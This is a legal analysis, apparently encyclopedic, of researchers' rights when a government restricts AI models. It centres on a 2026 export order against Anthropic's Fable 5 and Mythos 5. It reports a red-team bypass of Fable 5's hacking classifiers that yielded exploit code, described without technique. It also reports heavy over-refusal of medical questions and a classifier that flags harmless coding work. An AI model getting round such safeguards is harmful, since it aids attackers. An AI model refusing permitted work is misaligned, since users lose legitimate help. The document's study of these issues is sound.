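# Legal protection for independent researchers who study, test or use restricted AI systems

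## How governments restrict AI systems and what researchers can claim

Independent researchers test AI companies' systems for dangerous abilities, bias and ways around the safeguards. Governments have begun to restrict particular AI systems, often on national-security grounds, and a restriction aimed at a company or a foreign country can also stop this testing. A researcher's options then depend on the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, US export, computer-crime and copyright statutes, European rules on access to data, and the companies' terms for their customers.

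Consider a hypothetical researcher, a US citizen at an American university, who starts testing the AI model Claude Fable 5 in the week of its release. The AI company Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and the company cut off every customer in order to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order did not require Anthropic to cut off the researcher, but she lost access with half her questions still unasked. What could she claim in court?

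For many users, losing Fable 5 was probably just an inconvenience. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 software developers who had used the model in its first three days. During the 19-day suspension, the share of their code submissions that named Fable 5 fell from 82% to under 1%, and most of the work moved to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Projects accepted nearly the same share of submissions within a week. The rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, which was not statistically significant. Acceptance is a crude measure, because developers had approved 95% of their own submissions in a sample of 2,019. Still, they kept working at about their usual pace. Researchers who study Fable 5 itself cannot switch models in this way, because testing Opus 4.8 answers a different question.

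### Why outside testers need access

Independent evaluation is the testing of an AI system by people its developer does not employ or direct. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a March 2024 proposal by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, focuses on tests of models already on the market. It distinguishes these from the "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) that companies do before release with their own staff and experts they select. For example, Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations joined its staff in attacking Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch.

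An outsider who wants to check such an account has to use the model. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), criticised AI companies in general for advertising the results of their internal tests without releasing evaluations that others could reproduce.

Tests of Claude Fable 5 show what outside researchers can find. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested the model on medical questions, including 1,122 from RareBench, a diagnosis benchmark. The model refused 1,115 of these. Anthropic's release documentation had said that flagged questions would pass to Opus 4.8, which would then answer. In this study none did, and all 1,945 refusals across every question set came back under Fable 5's name. A setting may explain the mismatch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's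 newsletter, reported that the handover was automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but that testers who connected their software directly to the model had to switch it on. If so, the documentation was incomplete rather than false, but a hospital planning to build on the model would still want to know, and finding out required access to the model.

Test scores can also depend heavily on how testers count refusals, so a single figure can give buyers a poor idea of a product. Vals AI, a testing firm, scored Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions in two ways. Fable 5 got 93% and came second among all models when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but got 56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures.

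Access was limited even before the government intervened. Anthropic kept every user's questions and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs well-known tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic would have kept its private questions.

### Where the model runs

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A researcher with a downloaded copy can examine its internal workings, alter it, and repeat a test on exactly the same model a year later. An order to the developer does not remove her copy, so a government that wanted to stop her would have to forbid her to hold, run or share the weights.

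Fable 5 offered provider-only access, meaning the model stayed on its provider's servers and users reached it through an app or a programming interface (which lets one program send requests to another). The provider sees each question, decides which ones get through, and can change the filters without notice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* concluded that any score taken with the filters on described a "moving target". Provider-only access also means that a single letter to the company can cut off every user within hours.

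The type of access also affects a researcher's position in court. To stop her from running downloaded weights, a government has to act against her, and she can then challenge an order that names her or a law that plainly covers her. If she can use a model only through its provider, the order goes to the company. If she sues, she will face the argument that regulation of another party affected her only indirectly, and she will first have to prove standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy.

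### How governments restrict a system

An export order requires a company to get a licence before it sends a controlled item abroad or, in some cases, lets a foreign person use it inside the United States. The June 2026 order applied this requirement to two named models and even to access to them. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes this step as novel.

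A device ban forbids an app or model on government-owned equipment or networks, often including those of public universities. Employees can usually still use the product on their own phones. A professor at a university covered by the ban therefore can't use the product on the university's computers or network, but may continue at home if the research can be done there.

Criminal and copyright statutes can make a testing method or its output unlawful. Longpre and colleagues name two American laws that can apply to testing methods. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal statute against hacking, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The output can be unlawful when, for example, someone checks whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children and it does. Unlike an export order, these statutes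 leave the system on the market, but the tester risks a lawsuit or prosecution, which may be enough to deter a cautious university.

### Who owes the researcher what

The term "protection" for researchers covers several things, which differ in who owes the duty and therefore in what a judge could order.

A right against interference binds the government. In the United States, the main such right is freedom of speech, which the First Amendment to the Constitution protects. If the researcher won on this ground, the court would forbid the government to enforce all or part of its order. That would not give her a right to use Fable 5. Anthropic could choose whether to switch the model back on, and might leave it off because it cost too much to run.

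Where a legislature has created a statutory right of access, a regulator or court can make a company comply with it. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can obtain internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study certain risks to society. The Act's right of access covers platform data and is not a general right to test AI models. American researchers have mostly lacked even this right to data.

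A company's own promise not to retaliate against researchers is called a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two kinds. A "legal" safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly, and a "technical" one is a promise not to close their accounts or slow their access. A company that has made only the legal promise can still close a researcher's account halfway through a study without breaking its promise, so researchers should check which promises a company has made. For the work behind the Stanford brief, the same group reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Those findings date from 2024, and company policies change often.

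None of these protections can substitute for the others. A promise from Anthropic would not have helped the researcher on 12 June, because the company wanted to restore access but could not lawfully do so. Nor would the First Amendment have protected her if Anthropic had closed her account because her questions broke its rules.

### Why the Constitution does not bind the company

The First Amendment limits only state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. It applies to federal agencies, state legislatures and public universities, but not to private companies, however large they are or however much people depend on them. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). Two producers said that the private non-profit running New York's public-access television channels had punished them for a film that criticized it. The Court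 held that running a forum for other people's speech does not by itself make a private body a state actor.

Officials cannot get around the First Amendment by pressuring a private company to suppress speech for them. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court let a lawsuit proceed against a New York regulator who, the association said, had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views on guns. So the researcher's claim does not fail just because Anthropic's engineers switched off Fable 5. They did so because of a government order, and the order is state action. She still has to show that the order restricted speech, and hers in particular.

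### How strictly a court looks

American judges first decide what kind of restriction a law imposes, because that determines which legal test they apply. This decision often settles the case, so lawyers on both sides argue hardest over it.

Ordinary review, which lawyers call rational-basis review, applies to laws that regulate business or conduct without seriously affecting speech. The government needs a legitimate aim and some rational connection between the aim and the law. It does not have to produce evidence, and it nearly always wins. If a judge regards Fable 5 as a product like a machine tool, the researcher's constitutional claim probably fails. She could still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded the powers Congress gave it, which is a claim about a statute rather than free speech.

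Under intermediate scrutiny, courts uphold a law that serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. They apply this test when a law restricts speech without targeting its content. The classic case is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his military draft card in protest, and the Court upheld his conviction because the government needed the cards to run the draft and would have punished the burning whatever its message. This test shifts the burden of justification to the government. In the Fable 5 case, its lawyers would have to explain why concern about hacking required cutting off an American who was asking about medical diagnosis, for example. They might answer that the order covered only foreign nationals and that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans too.

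Under strict scrutiny, a court upholds a law only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The test applies mainly to laws that single out speech for its content, as the Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), where a town had different rules for religious, political and other signs. Courts would very likely apply it to a ban on publishing ways around Fable 5's safeguards, and they strike down most laws they review this way. But a researcher could still lose, especially if the government cites national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court applied a test more demanding than intermediate scrutiny and still upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, largely because it deferred to the government's judgment of the danger.

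Courts also apply a heavy presumption against prior restraints, which are government orders or licence requirements that stop speech before it happens rather than punishing the speaker afterwards. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would harm national security. Licensing schemes for speech must also have procedural safeguards. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censor must decide quickly and, to ban a film, must go to court and prove that the law allows the ban.

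Criticism of the June order echoes those requirements. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), policy researchers and industry critics said that the United States was now regulating leading models by emergency intervention rather than by any clear process. But this complaint becomes a First Amendment argument only if the government is licensing speech. An export licence requirement for machine tools also blocks activity in advance, but it isn't called a prior restraint. The order also left researchers free to publish everything they had learned by 12 June, but took away the chance to learn more. That is a further difficulty for them, because American courts protect gathering information much less reliably than publishing it.

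### American law and the rest

The law on these questions is mostly American because American courts have decided the leading cases. Europe differs in two ways that matter to researchers. It has access rights like those in the Digital Services Act, and its judges apply a single test to restrictions on expression instead of choosing between levels of scrutiny as American courts do. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998, the government must show that its restriction had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. In practice, this means the judge weighs the harm to expression against the reasons for the restriction.

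## How an export-control order cut off access to two models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, which came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that checked each exchange and blocked any that looked like help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

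The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said that evening that it had received no specific details of the security concern. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

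Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic, quoted by DW, described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and he left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could work with Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was the more guarded product.

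On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to selected organisations. According to Lutnick's letter, as reported in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the company had agreed in return for the withdrawal to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

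### The test result behind the order

The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. With those safeguards bypassed, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that it could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), describes both this account and Anthropic's, which was that a tester had surfaced a handful of minor vulnerabilities the government already knew about. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including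 its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others can check it, at least on the models that stayed available. The Commerce Department has not published its own evidence.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that he declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre have tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. Officials could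 agree with that assessment and still think the remaining risk was too high, but nobody outside the government can tell whether they did.

This is an uncomfortable precedent for people who find flaws in AI models. Someone who reports a software flaw usually expects the company to repair it. Here the report contributed to an order that took the product away from everyone, including other testers who might have checked the finding. Because testers can't predict which findings will lead to a shutdown, a university researcher with a similar result may now hesitate to share it, or may tell only the company. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that officials threatened Amazon's researchers, though, and a tester who had found something dangerous might welcome a quick shutdown.

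In response, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit suspected bypasses of Fable 5. It also began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale might prevent overreaction to a minor finding, but it would not bind the Commerce Department.

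To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is a drawback for legitimate testers.

### Two legal grounds for one letter

The department's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. To restrict one company's exports quickly, BIS can send an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a stated export. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls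 Directive”*. The June letter was unusual because it covered foreign nationals of every country.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One was section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, the part of the Act on "emerging and foundational technologies". According to the official text at GovInfo, the president must set up a regular process, including a period for public comment, in which several departments identify technologies essential to national security. The commerce secretary then controls exports of technology "identified" in this way. According to the text on FindLaw, he may use interim controls, such as telling one person that an export needs a licence.

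The power to send a letter under section 4817 therefore seems to depend on whether somebody has already identified the technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the office of Representative Sam Liccardo, four members of the House asked Lutnick whether that had happened. Kessler's testimony only partly answers the question. He said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, but he was comparing is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments do review. He did not say whether anyone had identified models like Fable 5 under section 4817. If nobody had, section 4817 looks like a weak legal ground for the order.

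The other provision was section 744.22 of the regulations, which deals with foreign military intelligence. It allows BIS to require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will be put to a "military-intelligence end use". That means, roughly, helping to develop, produce, operate or maintain military equipment for an intelligence arm of certain countries' armed forces. Those countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few others under heavy US restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS starts from a presumption that it will deny the licence.

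A ban on all foreign nationals fits this provision badly because it treats a Norwegian biologist like a Russian intelligence officer. Commerce could argue that the text limits the countries where the harmful use must occur, but does not expressly limit which exports BIS may stop to prevent it, and that a user in Norway could pass something on to Moscow. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but called a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

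Both provisions also require an item to control. Section 744.22 applies to any "item subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). The item does not have to be on the government's list of specially controlled goods, so it probably doesn't matter much that the Trump administration had abandoned a 2025 rule that would have listed model weights. But the June letter was novel in naming the models themselves as the item, rather than their weights or source code.

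### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, exports include sending or taking an item out of the United States and releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind, called a deemed export, counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. American citizens and green-card holders are not foreign persons.

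BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines "release" narrowly, as a foreign person inspecting an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or someone passing these on in speech or writing. A Fable 5 user types a question and gets an answer but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out, never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

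BIS had also taken this view of cloud computing in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, when it treated remote use of software as outside export control if the user received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and software companies widely rely on them.

For a user in Toronto, the government would rely on the other kind of export, sending something out of the country. It would not have to show a release inside the United States, but it would still have to identify what crossed the border. The weights stayed on the provider's servers, and only the answer reached Toronto.

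Commerce can most easily justify controlling the model weights, but when only the provider has access to them, that control affects almost nobody except the provider's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that it might even lock out some of the people needed to fix the flaw. To justify cutting off ordinary users, Commerce has to show that using the model amounts to an export, and it has two arguments for this.

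The better argument, which Rozenshtein set out, concerns the model's answers. The regulations treat information as "technology" if it is necessary to develop or use an item they cover, and they cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build such software, the answer itself might be controlled technology, and sending it would plainly release it. This argument doesn't depend on whether the user ever received the model.

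I expect this argument to work for some answers and fail for most. An answer about a rare disease, for example, isn't information for building an attack tool. The June letter required a licence for the models as a whole and did not name the controlled items that their answers might help someone build. Answers that no one has yet requested are also hard to distinguish from the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release. Rozenshtein himself wrote that a blanket ban would have to be justified as prevention, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The legal argument therefore depends on the disputed test result.

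The other argument is that users can copy a model through its answers. In distillation, someone asks a model a great many questions and trains a second model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this, so Commerce could quote the company's own warnings. If a user can extract the model's abilities, the argument goes, giving her access amounts to handing over the technology.

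Harvard Law Review's reply is based on how the regulations treat ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes reverse-engineer object code into an imperfect version of the source, though the work is slow. Yet the definition of a deemed export expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse-engineering does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make answering a few questions through a chatbot a deemed export. The reply is weaker for someone who is distilling the model on a large scale, and weaker again for users abroad, because the object-code exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States.

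In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would close this gap by letting BIS control foreign persons' remote access to items under its jurisdiction. The bill had not become law when Mayer Brown's lawyers wrote on 30 June 2026, and they took it as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. Courts usually give little weight to bills that have not been enacted, since legislators may only want to clarify an existing power. If Congress enacts the bill, the argument that a prompt releases nothing would help foreign researchers much less, although BIS would still need a valid reason to require the licence.

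### Exclusions a researcher could invoke

Even if access to a model can be an export, the regulations exclude some information. Two of these exclusions matter most to researchers, and a third belongs to a different body of law.

The exclusion for published information covers unclassified technology and software released to the public without restrictions on further distribution. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists ways to do this, including posting on a public website, unlimited distribution at an open conference, and subscriptions that anyone can buy. Submitting a manuscript to a journal, or sending it to foreign co-authors or reviewers, also counts if the author intends the information to become public on acceptance.

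This exclusion strongly protects a finished paper or transcripts on a public website. It probably also covers the weights of an open-weight model, at least where the licence lets people pass them on freely. Section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the regulations, so BIS could not easily use a letter like the one in June against someone sharing such weights. It could try to change the rule first. The exclusion already has exceptions for some encryption software and for certain files that let a machine make gun parts, so an exception for powerful models is conceivable.

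According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic had a plausible claim to the exclusion for Fable 5 too, because it had sold the model so widely. Anthropic never published the weights, which weakens the claim, but Commerce can't rely too heavily on that. If typing a question into Fable 5 releases the model's technology, then Anthropic had been releasing it since 9 June to anyone who paid for a subscription, which looks a lot like publication. Commerce might answer that the company's terms limited what customers could do with the material. The claim is much weaker for Mythos 5, which went to a few chosen partners.

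The exclusion for fundamental research protects results. Under BIS's § 734.8, it covers technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics, if the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted secrecy for commercial or national-security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts whether or not a journal accepts it. BIS has also said, in guidance on its blacklist of foreign organisations, that collaboration limited to fundamental research cannot fall under the blacklist's licence rules. The same reasoning ought to apply to an is-informed letter, which rests on the same part of the regulations, but BIS has not said so.

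Under a note in the rule, the exclusion does not apply to controlled technology released so that someone can conduct the research. If access to Fable 5 was controlled, nobody was entitled to it merely because they intended to publish their results.

Researchers can also lose the exclusion through the agreements they sign. A company that sponsors a study may review the draft to make sure it does not accidentally reveal the company's confidential information. But if the researchers accept wider restrictions on publishing, the results do not qualify for it until those restrictions end.

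Any results that researchers choose to keep restricted come under the regulations if they are the kind of technology the regulations cover. A team that finds a way past a model's safeguards will often publish the general finding and withhold the working details, as is normal in responsible disclosure. By withholding them, the team may lose the exclusion for those details and need a licence to share them with a foreign colleague.

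The third exclusion comes from sanctions law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreign countries and people in an emergency, and the Treasury Department runs many sanctions under it. Its Berman Amendment bars the government from using the Act to control "informational materials", such as books and films. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act instead, so the amendment does not directly limit his letter. One Anthropic customer still cited the amendment in a lawsuit filed on 23 June.

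The exclusion would matter more if the government tried again to cut off access through the Treasury, which already restricts some cloud services to Russia. Even then, the exclusion protects materials that already exist, and a model writes its answer only after the user asks, so a saved transcript would fit the exclusion better than live access to the model.

### A Canadian researcher in Boston

The June order would have covered a Canadian postdoctoral researcher who was working at a Boston university on a temporary visa and studying how Fable 5 handles medical questions, because she would have counted as a foreign person. If she had held a green card, the order would not have covered her, but she would still have lost access along with everyone else.

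Suppose she only sends the model prompts. The order covered her by its terms, as a foreign national in the United States. To defend applying it to her, Commerce would have to show that Fable 5's answers released technology to her. If they did, the release would count as an export to Canada, which is not one of the countries in section 744.22, so Commerce would also need some reason to think she might pass the technology to one of those countries. Her legal position seems good on both points, but it would not have helped her keep working, because Anthropic would have had to apply for the licence and BIS would have started from a presumption of refusal.

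It would be risky for a researcher on a visa to borrow an American colleague's login to a service that had stayed open. A person who causes a release to herself, including by using someone else's password, needs the same authorisation as an exporter would. She has a defence if using the model does not count as a release, but as a visa holder she may not want to test that argument.

Commerce would have a much stronger case if Anthropic had let her project examine the model's weights. The weights are probably technology, and inspecting them would reveal it to her, so this would be a deemed export to Canada and the order would have required a licence. She could argue that weights are closer to object code, which the definition of a deemed export leaves out, but that argument is untested. The fundamental-research exclusion would not help, because the weights are an input to her research, not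 a result of it. If the model were open-weight, she could download a copy herself and rely on the exclusion for published information.

Reading a colleague's transcripts is the safest of the three. The letter required a licence for the models and did not mention old answers. Most of the transcripts would contain medical text, and the regulations don't cover information that isn't "technology", according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Any that contained working attack code might qualify as technology, but the research exclusion could protect them if the team meant to publish them. If the team had decided to keep that code confidential, the colleague should talk to the university's export-control office before showing it to her.

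### What a court could review

Someone who thinks a federal agency has broken the law normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. That statute requires agencies to seek public comment on many new rules, and it lets judges overturn decisions that are arbitrary, badly explained or beyond the agency's powers. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the functions officials exercise under it from the ordinary rules on agency procedure and judicial review, with two exceptions (section 4821, official text at GovInfo).

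The exceptions concern penalties. If the government tried to fine Anthropic for disobeying, the company could demand a formal hearing first. But it would have had to defy the order and risk prosecution to get that hearing, and the exceptions don't help a researcher who has only lost access.

This rules out many of the most natural objections to the June order. A plaintiff can't simply argue that Commerce ignored the evidence about other models, treated Anthropic differently from its competitors or failed to explain its decision. Those are standard arguments under the Administrative Procedure Act, and some seem strong here.

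A plaintiff can still bring an ultra vires claim, arguing that the department acted wholly outside its powers. That claim would include the arguments about "release" and the missing identification under section 4817. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases where an agency has gone entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. A strained reading of "release" may not meet that test, particularly since much of the argument against it rests on BIS's own regulations and past opinions.

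Constitutional claims have a better chance of being heard. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed Central Intelligence Agency employee, the Supreme Court held that Congress must say so clearly if it wants to stop judges from hearing such claims. Section 4821 does not mention the Constitution. A researcher challenging an order like this one would therefore probably lead with a First Amendment claim, and would have to persuade the court that a model or its answers are speech.

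## Whether a model and its outputs count as speech

A researcher who argues that an AI system is speech has to say which part of it she means. Engineers write source code to train and run a model. Training produces the weights, and running the model produces outputs, such as an answer or an image. American courts have protected source code as speech in several cases, have been inconsistent about outputs and have not yet ruled on weights. A Fable 5 customer received only outputs, while someone who downloads an open-weight model receives the weights and usually some code.

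### Source code and the encryption cases

In the 1990s, the US government controlled exports of encryption software much as it controlled exports of weapons. Encryption software scrambles messages so outsiders can't read them. Three people who wanted to share code challenged the controls.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export a textbook called *Applied Cryptography* and a disk containing source code printed in it. The State Department let him send the book anywhere but required a licence for the disk. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington assumed that the First Amendment covered the code but upheld the licence requirement. Applying the *O'Brien* test, the judge reasoned that the government restricted the disk because a ready-to-use copy would help foreign targets of American spying hide their messages, not because it objected to the ideas on it. An appeals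 court sent the case back in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over regulation of encryption exports, and never ruled on the speech question.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, won at first. The State Department had refused him permission to share an encryption program called Snuffle or an academic paper describing it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the trial judge ruled that the First Amendment protected the paper, the source code and even the object code that computers run. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed about the source code and declined to rule on object code. It compared cryptographers' use of code to mathematicians' use of equations. The government argued that it was regulating only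 what the code did inside a computer. The panel answered that programmers also write source code for people to read, and that code does not lose its protection just because it also controls a computer.

That opinion has no legal force, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it after agreeing to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, Bernstein challenged what was left of them, and in 2003 a judge dismissed his case because he faced no concrete threat of enforcement. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, write that the government changed its rules and made the case moot, which is closer, although the case went on for longer than their account implies.

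*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is the ruling still in force. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, and that judges should apply intermediate scrutiny because the code also performs a function. But the Commerce Department had just rewritten the export rules, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Its holding on source code binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

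None of the three won a lasting judgment against the encryption controls. Later litigants have tended to establish that code is speech but still lose their cases. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), as Atkinson and colleagues report, the government conceded that readable code is expressive, but still won because the ban on breaking digital locks was aimed at what the code does.

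After the June order, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had represented Bernstein, said that code is "still speech" and that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption. Rozenshtein considers the slogan a misreading of *Bernstein*, which showed only that code can be speech, and the case law supports him. These rulings are most useful to a researcher for protecting programs she writes herself, such as scripts that send questions to Fable 5 and score its answers. They protect the model only if a court accepts that weights or outputs resemble source code.

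### Whether weights express anything

Rozenshtein says model weights don't count as speech. A programmer can read a short piece of source code and see what its author meant, but an expert who looks at a model's weights sees billions of numbers and learns almost nothing. People also don't send each other weights to explain an idea. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) agree in *Securing the Weights* and classify sharing weights as conduct. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of possible licensing laws, predicts that the First Amendment will protect a model's algorithms but not its weights.

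Researchers learn a great deal from running and dissecting weights, but Rozenshtein argues that this doesn't make the weights speech. The argument comes from law professor Orin Kerr's criticism of *Junger*. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech, because by that reasoning every object would be speech about itself.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with the law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, adds that no human writes the weights, because an automated process sets them during training. The three also apply a Supreme Court test under which conduct is expressive if someone intended to convey a particular message and people who saw it would probably understand that message. They conclude that raw weights meet neither condition.

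The lawyer Michel Paradis takes the opposite view of language models in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He separates a system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. The weights encode a huge collection of human writing, and people decide what goes into the collection and how much each part counts. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's. The law already protects people who compile other people's speech, so Paradis asks at what point in training that protection disappears.

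He responds to the claim that nobody can read weights by arguing that nobody can read a CD or a digital photograph without a machine to decode it either. Music has no literal meaning, yet the First Amendment protects it.

The unreadability argument is weaker than it first looks. The Lawfare article supports it by citing a project in which leading experts needed months to begin interpreting a medium-sized model, but those experts were reading weights, though slowly. The particular-message test is also doubtful. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), a case about a parade, the Supreme Court said that speech needs no narrow, easily stated message, and gave Jackson Pollock's paintings as an example.

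Paradis compares model weights to a CD, but a CD plays back the song that someone recorded, while the same weights can produce arguments for and against almost anything. He concedes this difference but argues that it doesn't matter under existing doctrine. He may be right, though no court has had to decide the question.

The better argument against Rozenshtein concerns the level of scrutiny. If a court agrees that weights are partly expressive, it would still ask why the government restricted them. Strict scrutiny should apply if officials object to the opinions in the training data. If their concern is the model's ability to write attack code, intermediate scrutiny probably applies under *Corley* and *Junger*, as it did to source code that people can read. A researcher who wants to share a modified open-weight model can therefore expect intermediate scrutiny at best, and ordinary review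 if Rozenshtein is right.

Rozenshtein allows an exception that matters to researchers. A government could not justify banning a video game by pointing out that its object code is unreadable, because the ban would stop people from playing the game. Similarly, a restriction on sharing weights might violate the rights of people who need the weights to use the model. He thought this would rarely matter, since most people use models through the cloud, but the exception fits researchers who study open-weight models quite well.

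### Whether anyone speaks through the outputs

Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that a model's answers are no one's protected speech. The model has no constitutional rights. Its developer built it to produce almost any statement, including countless ones that nobody at the company has thought of or would agree with. If a user asks for the model's favourite number, for example, there are infinitely many possible answers, and a programmer would reject nearly all of them. Salib compares developers to parents, who do not speak through their children. The answer isn't the user's speech either, since she asked in order to hear something new. The company can't claim it as its own speech, because a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it.

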